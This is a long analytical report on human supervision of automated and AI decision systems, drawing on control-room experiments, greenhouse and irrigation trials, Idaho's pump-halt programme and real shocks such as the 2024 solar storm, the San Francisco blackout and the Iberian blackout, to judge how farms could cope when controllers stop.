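The third supervisor accepts as many recommendations as the model gets right, so her acceptance rate looks ideal. But she makes more mistakes than someone who agrees with everything, because most of the recommendations she rejects are correct. The careful supervisor improves on the model by only two decisions in 100. Whether that justifies her time depends on how much damage a mistaken closure does.

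*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* measured people's stated willingness to rely on each system in later tasks, which it distinguishes from actual reliance and from performance. So if a supplier reports that 95 percent of farmers would use an assistant again, that is no evidence that the farmers would reject a wrong instruction from it.

Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer's help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A manager who has to inspect every recommendation to water a field may have less attention left for a recommendation to stop the water during a frost.

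### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared several kinds of help for control-room operators. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, and analysed the results of 87.

Participants worked in four groups. The first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had a system that prioritised the alarms, and the third had that system and on-screen procedures. The fourth had all of this and an AI adviser, which detected faults early, explained their possible consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the situation.

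Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to keep the tank's pressure steady while switching to a backup that started slowly.

The third fault, which was harder, was a cooling system problem that only a worker out in the plant could repair. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute. The fault also caused an alarm flood, meaning that alarms arrived faster than a person could deal with them. A farm manager would be in a similar position if she had to keep a barn cool while a technician drove over.

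Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the added help had no effect. Each row compares a group with the one before it.

| Help added | Two simpler faults | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms | Fewer alarms in the first (p = 0.033), little other change | Fewer operators let the reactor overheat (p = 0.034) |
| Procedures on the screen | Faster response in the first (p = 0.029) | No significant change in errors (p = 0.555) |
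| AI adviser | Faster reaction and recovery in both (p below 0.001) | No significant change in errors (p = 0.176) |

With the simpler faults, the AI adviser helped people act sooner. They also set the controls more accurately in the second scenario, so the adviser seems to have improved their choices too. In the alarm flood, the only significant change was that they acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues conclude that operators should not rely too heavily on such systems in very demanding situations.

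The adviser may still have helped in the flood, because the last two groups had only 21 people each. Even if it had halved the share of operators who made an error, from 50 to 25 percent, an experiment of this size would have had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The evidence for prioritised alarms is also uncertain, because the p-value of 0.034 comes from one of 31 comparisons between the first two groups. At the usual threshold of 0.05, one or two of those would appear significant by chance. However, the group with prioritised alarms also kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002), which makes a real benefit more plausible.

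The number of alarms that people acknowledge is hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues treat a higher number as a sign of better alarm management when comparing groups, but they also say that acknowledging many alarms can mean an operator has failed to pick out the critical one. A farm manager who taps "OK" on thirty messages may have understood none of them, so a software log of her taps does not prove human oversight.

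All three faults were in the plant, so the experiment did not show what operators would do if the AI adviser itself gave bad instructions. The experiment with nuclear crews had the same gap.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator with 47 participants and reports that AI support lowered their perceived workload and raised their situation awareness. The two papers come from one research project and may share participants, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

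Abbas and colleagues also summarise an experiment on nuclear operations with 32 graduate students. A system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event cut both errors and decision time by 25 percent. This gain is useful when the computer's suggestions are usually good. But if a farm's manager needs 20 minutes to reach the barn, cutting a four-minute decision to three hardly changes the result.

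### Power-grid operators

Grid control rooms are more like regional food production than a single chemical plant is, because a fault in one place can spread. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) reports that these control rooms are only beginning to use AI decision support. GridOptions, one of the first tools in use, gives operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and lets them choose. The framework recommends introducing such tools gradually, so that operators can learn how the tools behave and how far to trust them.

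AI4REALNET, a European research project, developed a method for testing AI assistants with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the method has 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures, which cover the AI's reliability and operators' workload and trust. Its simulations can include cyberattacks and equipment failures. The test protocol is not evidence that supervisors perform better with an assistant. The method could be adapted to an irrigation network, but it would also need to record whether supervisors noticed wrong advice, because they should not trust a faulty assistant.

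### Fewer and better alarms

Better alarm design is one of the cheaper improvements a farm can make. Prioritising alarms did not significantly reduce their number during the flood (p = 0.584), so any benefit probably came from making the important ones easier to find. In a regional shock, software could also combine alarms that have the same cause. For example, it could replace 400 pump alarms with a single message that 400 farms have lost their forecast service, which would be much easier to act on.

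Alarms also need to reveal faults that automatic control masks. Bainbridge warns that a controller can compensate for a failing part until the controller reaches its limit. Suppose one of a barn's ten fans is wearing out and the controller runs the other nine faster. The temperature stays normal, so a temperature alarm doesn't sound, and the manager learns of the problem only when the nine fans can't keep the barn cool on a hot afternoon. An alarm for unusually high fan speed might have alerted her a week earlier.

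Requiring operators to keep a log is a weak way to make them pay attention, because Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A record of hourly barn temperatures therefore does not prove that anyone was paying attention.

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found benefits from showing operators what automation was doing to individual components, but could not reproduce them for automation that carried out whole procedures. For a farm, this supports displaying a valve's actual position and why it closed. It gives less support to the idea that a manager can supervise an AI agent through a long emergency sequence just by watching a running account of its actions.

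### Practice by hand

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that is not possible. Operators can learn how a process behaves from a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and precise reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should also cover general ways of solving problems.

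She bases her recommendation on how skills develop and fade, and does not report a measured effect. Still, trying it on a farm would be inexpensive. A poultry manager could run the fans from the manual panel for half an hour on a cool day, when a mistake would do little harm. An orchard may need frost protection on only a few nights a year, and if a controller handles all of them, the grower gets no practice. The grower could start the pump and set the valves by hand each March, before the blossom opens.

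Bainbridge also recommends thoroughly rehearsed responses for faults that leave a little time, but not enough to work out a solution. In a poultry house, this might mean opening the side curtains first, to give the manager time to look for the electrical fault. She then needs to make only one quick decision, one she has already practiced many times.

### Leaving the choice to the person

Designers can have software find a fault and leave the decision to a person. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) tested this with pilots. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. On a farm, the equivalent would be a controller that located a suspected burst and prepared the command to close the valve,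 and a manager who decided whether to send it.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored a range of such divisions as a way of keeping people involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the evidence that a middle level is best as mixed. The 2014 meta-analysis did not find an ideal level either, but it supports keeping people involved in decisions if they may have to take over.

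Another approach is for the AI to limit the person's options instead of recommending one. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested this in games that required a series of decisions and reports that it improved people's choices. Outside a game, the list may omit the right action. For example, if a main burst on a frosty night, a choice between "stop the pump" and "keep pumping" would leave out isolating the packing shed.

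A designer can also make the manager record her own judgement before she sees the model's advice. Suppose the model is right about a suspected burst 90 percent of the time, she is right 80 percent of the time from the flow meter and a camera, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 74 percent of cases, and their shared answer will be right about 97 percent of the time. In the other 26 percent, the disagreement warns her to investigate further. If she sees the advice first and copies it, they will always agree, but the answer will be right only 90 percent of the time.

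This benefit was calculated, not observed in an experiment, and it disappears if she and the model rely on the same misleading meter. The extra step also takes time, so it suits an intake that can safely stay open for ten more minutes but would be a mistake in a hot barn.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Like Inagaki and Sheridan, she would also let machines act where people are too slow. She argues that nobody should build the process if designers can't make that automatic response reliable and the harm would be unacceptable.

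### From students at one screen to a region in trouble

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis. The three that used experts showed no clear difference, but three studies are too few to rule one out. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If so, larger student experiments would not solve the problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full simulator.

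Farm supervisors differ from both groups because they may be driving, milking or asleep when a controller alerts them, and may have only a phone to look at. Participants in a control-room experiment sit in front of the right screen and expect something to happen. In Amazu and colleagues' two simpler scenarios, the fault began one minute after the start, so those scenarios could not measure the loss of attention that Bainbridge describes after half an hour. A farm that relied on the participants' reaction times would probably overestimate its manager's ability to notice a fault.

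The chemical-plant experiment also gave each participant one plant with one main fault at a time. In a regional shock, a supervisor might face hundreds of sites, and some farms might wait in the queue for most of a day. If every site uses the same model, she may also see the same wrong recommendation hundreds of times and take the repetition as evidence that it is right.

A supplier or water authority could test for this before a real shock. It could give experienced supervisors a simulation of 50 farms after an hour of uneventful monitoring, make the model wrong on half of them for the same reason, and cut the phone links to ten. For each farm, the testers would record when the supervisor noticed the problem, how much time was left, and whether she made the right choice.

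## Field trials and systems in daily use

Trials in greenhouses and fields last for weeks or months, so they show better than control-room experiments how often a controller goes wrong and what losses a mistaken stop causes. However, most have taken place in ordinary seasons, often with staff close by. The most instructive example of a halt shared by many farms is in Idaho, where a power company switches off irrigation pumps on summer afternoons and evenings under published rules.

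### The greenhouse competition at Wageningen

Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has run the *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, a competition in automated growing, since 2018. It has held four editions and announced a fifth for 2026. Each team controls a 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment remotely. The team's software chooses settings for heating, ventilation, light, carbon dioxide and water, and an ordinary climate computer reads the settings every five minutes and operates the equipment. Staff on site do the manual work, such as harvesting.

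Three papers report detailed results. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* covers the 2018 results. The other two papers are *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) and *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Season and crop | Net profit of the five teams | Comparison group and its profit | People's part in the teams' decisions |
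|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, cucumber | €7.38 to €24.78 per m² | Experienced growers, €21.18 | Expert rules corrected extremes and mostly decided pruning |
| 2019–20, cherry tomato | €3.19 to €6.86 per m² | Experienced growers, €3.10 | Every team kept people in the decision loop |
| 2024, dwarf tomato | €0.04 to €0.34 per m² per day | The organisers' own algorithm, €0.13 | None after the first 12 days, except for approved interventions |

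Five teams grew lettuce with fully autonomous algorithms, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Familiar face leads team Koala to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

Only one of the five teams made a larger profit than the growers in 2018. All five did so in the next edition, but three were ahead by less than €0.50 per square metre. The growers' harvest was among the three largest that season, but they came last in profit because they spent more. They used 33 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, while the winning team used 12.9. They also doubled the number of stems near the end, which raised their labour costs. In a food shortage, harvest size would matter more than profit, and on that measure the algorithms had little or no lead.

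Each strategy had only one compartment, so differences between compartments, or luck, may explain some of the results. The 2024 trial provides no evidence on whether algorithms beat growers, because no growers took part.

That trial restricted human involvement most strictly. The organisers approved an intervention only if the whole crop was at risk or the cause lay outside the team's control, and charged a penalty of €0.10 per pot. For Trigger, a team that earned €0.13 per square metre per day, one penalty amounts to almost a third of the profit. A charge like this discourages needless overrides, but it could also make a team hesitate when its crop is in danger.

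### Two occasions when the water ran short

Trigger needed an intervention because its algorithm stopped the irrigation completely. The algorithm used the weight of some pots on a scale to decide when to water. The team had told staff how many pots to put on the scale each time they moved the plants further apart, but the algorithm still misinterpreted the readings, because the same weight meant something different once the number of pots had changed. Apparently no part had broken.

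The team could follow its crop only on a public dashboard showing the last two days of data. The team saved the crop because someone looked at the dashboard, the organisers agreed to step in, and the connection to the greenhouse worked. A regional network failure would have removed at least one of these conditions.

Between the lockout and the harvests, the six algorithms ran their compartments for about 380 days in total. One complete stop in that time corresponds to about one a day across 400 similar greenhouses. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single event, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from one stop every five or six weeks to six a day. Commercial software should do better than these algorithms, which were on their first attempt with an unfamiliar crop. Still, a supplier with 400 customers should expect stops like this and have someone watching for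 them.

In the other case, in 2018, a team called deep_greens had trouble with its remote connection, and its cucumbers received very little water for several days in October. The harvest dipped and the team never caught up. Its final profit was €7.38 per square metre, €13.80 less than the growers'. Heating accounts for about €2 of that gap and lower income for about €12, although the team's growing strategy, and not only the water shortage, may have reduced its income.

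By 2024, the teams had a simple protection against lost connections: they wrote settings for the next few days in advance, so the climate computer could keep running if the connection failed. Maree and colleagues report that data arrived late or sensor connections failed several times, and that the algorithms' fallbacks worked. This is good evidence for letting a local controller follow the last approved plan. However, the plan becomes outdated as conditions change. Settings written on Monday for a cool, cloudy week could leave the crop short of water if Thursday turns hot.

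These failures were accidental, as the 2024 trial included no planned disturbance. Staff inspected the greenhouses regularly, did technical maintenance and checked the plants for pests. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the algorithms would perform if a storm cut the power and kept the staff at home.

### Learned irrigation in orchards and fields

*Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) tested a program that had learned to irrigate by trial and error. At 11 p.m. each day, the program set how long the sprinkler beside each of six almond trees would run. Because it set the sprinklers only once a day, training it in a real orchard would have taken 384 years, so Ding trained it in a soil-water simulator. In a 15-day test, it used up to 9.52 percent less water than a conventional rule that replaces the water lost through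 evaporation and through the plants' leaves.

Before the system carries out a decision, a soil model predicts the resulting moisture. If the soil would become too dry or too wet, the system applies the amount given by the conventional rule instead. This design can correct a mistaken halt, because a decision not to water a dry tree counts as unsafe. But the soil model comes from the simulator in which the program learned, so if the simulator overestimates how much water the soil holds, the program may water too little and the check may approve it.

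*Optimization of water-saving irrigation decision using dynamic spatiotemporal graph neural networks* reports a larger test across three regions and two growing seasons. Model-guided irrigation used 12 to 16 percent less water than usual practice, and yields rose by about 4 percent. The saving came partly from waiting to irrigate until predicted soil moisture was close to the level at which the crop suffers. In one region, the number of irrigations fell from 14 to 11.

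Waiting longer to water leaves less water in the soil if the pump then stops. In the earlier maize example, a pump that stopped at 18 percent soil moisture left the grower three days before growth suffered. If the controller waited until 15 percent before watering, she would have only 18 hours. An efficient schedule therefore makes every halt more urgent, and a grower who expects storms or a power shortage would do well to raise the threshold beforehand, even though this wastes some water.

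Hot weather has tested at least one system. *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato*, a review, describes a three-year field trial in which a model advised on irrigation. Water use fell by about a third without a significant loss of yield, but not all of the saving came from the model, because the plan gave the crop only 80 percent of its estimated water needs. In a year of severe heat, the crop produced about as much per litre of water as a fully irrigated one. That result is more informative than one from a mild season, but it doesn't show what happens when the pumps or the data fail.

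The review also reports a 56-day field test of a machine-learning irrigation scheduler whose recommendations were 97.88 percent accurate, so about one in 47 was wrong. The figure does not separate recommendations that wasted water from those that withheld it, although withholding water could do far more harm in a dry spell.

### Language models that look after plants

The developer Martin DeVido gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, control of a tomato plant called Sol. About every 30 minutes, the model checked the sensors and decided whether to switch on a grow light, heat mat, fan or water pump, according to dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant*. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), which advertises a talk by DeVido at a company event, claims that the plant lived for 100 days without human intervention.

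The same page mentions a crash on day 30 and a "guardian" program for recovering from failures. Vedhathiri reports in *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support* that a hardware failure shut the system down at one point, which may have been the day 30 crash. DeVido, writing as d33v33d0, says in *CLAUDE + SOL* that the plant had no human backup and no safety net. But the guardian program was a safety net of a kind, and it may be the most useful part of the design for a farm.

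The trial had one plant and, as far as the published accounts show, no comparison plant on an ordinary timer, so a timer and a thermostat might have done just as well. DeVido has since grown more tomatoes in Boise. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* explains that he plants the seedlings and the model sets how much water they get.

Researchers have also tested language models for controlling greenhouse climate. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) used a real greenhouse measuring only 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres. At full speed, its fan could replace all the air in about eight seconds, so a ventilation mistake would be much easier to reverse than in a commercial greenhouse. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) describes several ways for a language model to control greenhouse temperature. In the simplest,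 the model answers directly. In another, it proposes several sets of commands and tests them in a prediction model before choosing one.

Most of the longer tests are simulations. *SlowLab* (2026) gives AI agents a year of greenhouse experiments that they cannot undo, but warns that its numbers do not predict results in a real greenhouse. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) has language-model agents manage a crop through a 241-day season, and tests them with weather and soil unlike those used to train a competing learned system. These conditions are closer to a planned disturbance, but they differ from an equipment failure such as a dead pump. The comparison also includes a strategy that never waters or fertilises, which is in effect a halt lasting the whole season.

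*Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) combines a language model with crop simulations to advise growers during the season. In its irrigated region, following the advice raised grain yields by an average of 15 percent compared with following a fixed calendar. The gain was 7 percent in a year of well-spread rain and 29 percent in a year with a long dry spell. Adaptive control may therefore help most when the weather is unusual, which counts against switching to a fixed calendar at the first sign of trouble. But the calendar still produced about 8.5 tonnes per hectare in the dry year, so a farm that lost contact with the system and fell back on the calendar would have lost the extra yield but kept most of its crop.

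Water savings alone are a poor way to judge any of these systems. *Mimir* (2026) points out in its evaluation of language-model irrigation that a controller that does nothing uses the least water, but the crop suffers. A supplier who advertises low water use should therefore also report yields and how many days the crop was short of water.

### Idaho's automatic halt for irrigation pumps

Idaho Power, an electricity company, pays farmers to let it turn off their irrigation pumps when demand is high. Idaho Power's *About the Program* describes two options: a device on the farm stops the pump automatically, or the company gives notice and the farmer switches it off. The programme can reduce peak demand by more than any of the company's other programmes, according to a document on the website of the state regulator, the Idaho Public Utilities Commission.

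The main terms come from Idaho Power's *Irrigation Peak Rewards* and two programme summaries by Idaho Power.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Days | Monday to Saturday, except holidays |
| Number of events | At least three a season |
| Maximum length | 4 hours a day, 16 hours a week and 60 hours a season |
| Notice before the stop | Four hours, though the company promises this only for manual control |
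| Notice before the end | 30 minutes |
| Opting out | By telephone, before or during the event |
| Price of opting out | $6.25 per kilowatt of billed demand each time, or $3.25 in the early time window |
| Limit on these fees | The farmer's total credit for the season |
| System emergency | The company may turn pumps off outside these limits without paying |

This is a commanded stop, since the reason for it has nothing to do with the farm. Many crops can tolerate it because it is short. The maize in the earlier example would use about 1.3 millimetres of its 24-millimetre water reserve in four hours. Lettuce in shallow hydroponic channels could run dry in under three hours, so its grower should keep that pump out of the programme. Idaho Power also selects participants, but the criteria in its tariff concern the pump and the electrical system, so the grower has to judge what the crop can stand.

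The 2025 season began on 15 June, well after an orchard would normally need its pump to protect blossom from frost.

If nobody answers, the pump stops. The grower can then override the stop at a known price, which is about $469 for a 75-kilowatt pump under the standard terms. A grower who expects to lose $100 from four dry hours will leave the pump off, while one who has just planted vegetables and could lose $2,000 will pay. Most of the reduction in demand therefore comes from the farms that lose least by waiting, and the company doesn't need to know anything about their crops. A supervisor with 400 requests in a queue would have to ask growers questions to identify those farms.

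Farmers can also override the stop on the spot by resetting the main breaker, which Idaho Power treats as opting out, with the usual fee. A red light on the device shows that an event is under way. The manual override could be useful in a storm, because a farmer can reach the breaker when the telephone network is down.

The company can't change these terms alone. In September 2024 it submitted revisions for approval, nine months before the season in which it hoped to use them, and the Idaho Public Utilities Commission dealt with them in *Order No. 36449* (2025). A farmer therefore knows the rules before deciding whether to enrol.

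A similar irrigation programme run by the energy company Enel appears to stop pumps for about half as many hours a season as Idaho's maximum. Enel's *Program Rules* mention an average of eight events a season, each lasting about four hours, or about 32 hours in total. Farmers get four hours' notice and can withdraw a single pump.

The emergency clause is the weak point for anyone planning for a systemic shock. Farmers can use the daily and weekly limits to decide how much water to keep in the soil, but the company may exceed those limits when the grid is in serious trouble. The exception is reasonable because a grid collapse would stop every electric pump anyway. The regulator could still ask for a second set of limits for emergencies, or for a published order in which pumps lose power, so that farmers could prepare for a two-day stop as well as a four-hour one.

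A water authority could use much of this design for precautionary stops on a canal, setting a maximum closure time and telling growers when the water is due back. But it should not let growers pay a fee to keep drawing water during a stop. Running a pump during a power shortage mainly puts a little more strain on the grid, whereas watering salad crops with suspected sewage could make the people who eat them ill.

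### Canals and driverless tractors

Automatic gates can reduce the risk that a canal overflows when many farms stop drawing water, depending on which water level the gates control. Under upstream control, each gate holds the level just upstream of it steady and passes any surplus down the canal, where it may spill over the banks. Under downstream control, each gate responds to the level just downstream of it. When farms close their intakes, the water below the nearest gate rises, and that gate closes a little to keep the level steady. This raises the water behind it, so the next gate upstream also closes a little, and so on back to the source.

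Some gates do this with a float and a counterweight, without electricity or a network. A float cannot detect contamination, so such a canal still needs some way to shut out polluted water. Electronic gates can respond to more kinds of danger but can fail in more ways. A level sensor stuck on "high" could close a gate and cut off every farm downstream, even if the farms' own controllers were working.

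A driverless tractor can stop when its cameras detect an obstacle, then send an image to a person who decides whether it may continue. Machines built to the first edition of ISO 18497 normally need someone on site to restart them. Where remote restart is allowed, keeping the fleet running depends on how often the tractors stop and how quickly the supervisor responds.

Suppose one supervisor watches 20 tractors, each tractor works for an average of two hours between stops, and each stop takes her three minutes to deal with. She handles about ten stops an hour, which takes half her time. If dust cuts the average to 30 minutes, she faces up to 40 stops an hour but can clear only 20. On average, about ten tractors then stand idle, although nothing is wrong with them. A buyer should therefore ask how often the machines stop in dust, rain and low sun as well as in good conditions, and how many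 machines each supervisor covers, because a supervisor who responds quickly on a quiet day may not keep up when the whole district has dust.

### How widely AI controls infrastructure

Nobody has a good count of the farms, waterworks and power companies that let AI control equipment. The research organisation RAND Europe says in *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* that there is limited visibility of where organisations use AI, how much they depend on it and whether they could recover from a failure. It is working with the UK AI Security Institute on a way to monitor this. The project studies energy and water in detail, with additional analysis of food and telecommunications. The project page describes the methods but gives no results.

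Hemming, who leads the Wageningen competition, offered an informed opinion in Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) that no greenhouse grower had fully automated a crop from start to finish, though some already used autonomous temperature control. The use of autonomous temperature control matters more for halts, because a grower who makes every important decision herself can still lose a crop if the software that opens the vents stops on a hot day.

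RAND Europe plans to measure exposure to AI, the sources of fragility, and how well organisations can limit or manage a failure. Measuring these separately is sensible because a count of users would hide large differences in risk. If 400 farms share one supplier, a bad update can stop the pumps on all of them, but if ten suppliers with separate software serve 40 farms each, it can stop the pumps on only 40 farms.

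## What happened in real shocks

A planner who knows how many farms share a supplier can estimate how many pumps one bad update would stop, but not how long they would stay off or who would restart them. Past shocks provide some evidence on both. In a solar storm in 2024 and two large power cuts in 2025, machines stopped because they lost a signal or power, a protective device tripped, or they were waiting for a person's approval. In several cyberattacks and the US flight ban of November 2026, people decided to stop operations. Only some of these cases involve food, and an AI model did not halt a farm in any of them.

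### Tractors without satellite guidance

The strongest solar storm in 20 years began on 10 May 2024, when farmers in the US Midwest were planting corn. It disturbed the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that satellite positioning signals pass through, causing receivers to lose accuracy or lose the signal. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) describes guidance as "compromised or non-existent" for hours on 10 and 11 May. By then, US farmers used automated guidance on about 72 percent of planted land. During the last major storm, in 2003, fewer than 10 percent of industrial farm machines relied on GPS, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026).

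Some machines could not plant without a GPS signal. Michelle O'Connor, a corn farmer in Minnesota, told MPR News that her tractor has no switch for planting manually. In other cases, people decided to stop. Construction Equipment's *Solar activity knocks out GPS* reports that a John Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska advised customers to turn off RTK, their most precise positioning system, and called the accuracy of its StarFire satellite receivers "extremely compromised". Caution made sense because crooked rows are hard to correct. 404 Media's *Solar storm knocks out tractor GPS systems during peak planting season* describes a dealer's warning that farmers who planted with inaccurate guidance would have problems at harvest.

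Many farmers first assumed that their machines had broken, and found out only by talking to friends that they hadn't. Forecasters had warned airlines and power companies about the storm, but did not know how it would affect farms. Griffin and colleagues suggest a live regional notice of signal quality. They doubt that warnings would prevent the production losses, but a notice would save farmers from testing working equipment.

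The simplest fallback, mechanical row markers, worked best. These are arms on the planter that scratch a line in the soil for the next pass, and Farm Progress reports that the storm did not affect farmers who used them. Many others steered by hand and kept planting, but no driver can manually do what automated section control does, which is to shut off individual rows of a planter over ground that already has seed. Seed is expensive, so some farmers may have preferred to wait. Automated guidance had made it possible to use wider planters without markers, so the farms with the biggest machines were probably the least likely to have row markers.

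Restarting was easy because the machines worked again once the signal recovered. Farm Progress reported that the outage lasted at least four hours, with lingering effects, while MPR News reported that it lasted a couple of days in the Dakotas and northern Minnesota. Even a short delay mattered because weeks of rain had already held up planting. Farmers had planted 49 percent of the corn crop by 12 May, compared with 60 percent a year earlier.

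The loss to US farms from the GPS outage on May 10 is very uncertain. farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* proposed extrapolating from an older calculation, in which losing half a day at peak planting time cost a farm $2,684. Griffin's *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn* reports that talks and the media then repeatedly cited an early national estimate of $500 million. The fuller study by Griffin and colleagues puts the loss in 12 states between $69.6 million and $1.7 billion. The range is wide because the result depends on how many farms relied on the signal, how fast they could plant, and how much a delay reduces yield.

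Griffin and colleagues' summary also describes the national loss as a negligible one or two bushels per planted acre, but their highest estimate, 424 million bushels, is almost five bushels per acre. They modelled a typical farm because they considered no other method feasible, so none of these figures comes from comparing harvests on farms that stopped with harvests on farms that kept working. The storm is good evidence that one event can stop the same technology across many states, but it does not reliably show how large the resulting losses were.

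### Driverless cars waiting for an answer

The San Francisco blackout is the closest real match to the earlier example of 400 farm controllers all sending a request to one supervisor. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing.

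Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the delayed answers added to the congestion, although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped at first, but that the system became overloaded as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

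Waymo recorded 1,593 robotaxi stoppages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) explains that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but it seems to confuse stoppages with cars. Just over 800 taxis entered the blacked-out area, so each stopped about twice on average.

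The company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Suppose all 70 had been on duty with no other cities to cover, and each request had taken one minute. If 800 cars had requested help at the same moment, the last would still have waited more than 11 minutes.

It is sensible for a robotaxi to pause at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but staying there is not a safe state when a fire engine needs the lane. According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had earlier told the state regulator of a "small number of instances" of obstruction.

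The fallback was to send people to move the cars, which they did at least 63 times. Emergency staff could also call a company hotline, but the surge that delayed answers to the cars delayed those calls too. The city's emergency department called the hotline 31 times, and one employee waited on hold for 53 minutes. The hotline was a weak backup because it depended on the same overloaded company. California's later rules for driverless vehicles address this by requiring an answer within 30 seconds.

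Waymo did not suspend the service at once, because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. By evening, the power company's repair estimates had clearly been too optimistic. Waymo then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This halt was much larger than the one at the junctions, but it did less harm because the cars stopped out of the way.

Waymo has since changed the software so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and cars no longer need to request confirmation at each dark signal. This removes the queue of requests, but an incorrect message could now send every car across at once. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A farm supplier could make the same mistake if it tested its approval system with 20 customers and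 kept it unchanged for 400.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some taxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could depend on moving particular cars first. An assistant who sees and approves one car at a time may not know which cars those are.

Nobody has published an estimate of the financial loss. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car. The case shows that approval can fail when one event triggers many requests, but it doesn't show how many collisions the cars avoided by waiting or how much of the gridlock they caused. Waymo mainly blames the number of dark signals, which is plausible, though the company has an obvious interest in that explanation.

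### How protective trips blacked out Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The official investigation, by 49 grid and regulatory experts, found several interacting causes. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how automatic disconnections spread the failure.

Reactive power is a component of alternating current that does no useful work, but a surplus of it raises the voltage in that part of the grid. Generators can absorb the surplus, but their protective devices disconnect them if the voltage gets too high. When a generator in Spain disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further for the others and more of them reached their limits.

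The sequence was too fast for anyone to interrupt:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
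| 12:33:29 | Both countries are fully blacked out |

The last of these times comes from Digital Substation, a trade publication, which also reports that at least ten of the trips did not comply with requirements. Some devices measured the voltage far from where the generator joined the grid, and tripped instantly during a brief rise when the generator should have stayed connected. Spain also allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so its normal range ended close to the level at which generators disconnect.

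Each trip was meant to protect one owner's equipment, but together the trips removed the supply everyone depended on. Farm controllers could have a similar effect on a shared canal if each closed an intake to protect one field.

Automatic load shedding also started, but it could not stop the collapse because it corrects falling frequency, and the problem was excessive voltage. A safeguard with a narrow trigger and simple logic can work as designed and still fail to stop a different kind of fault.

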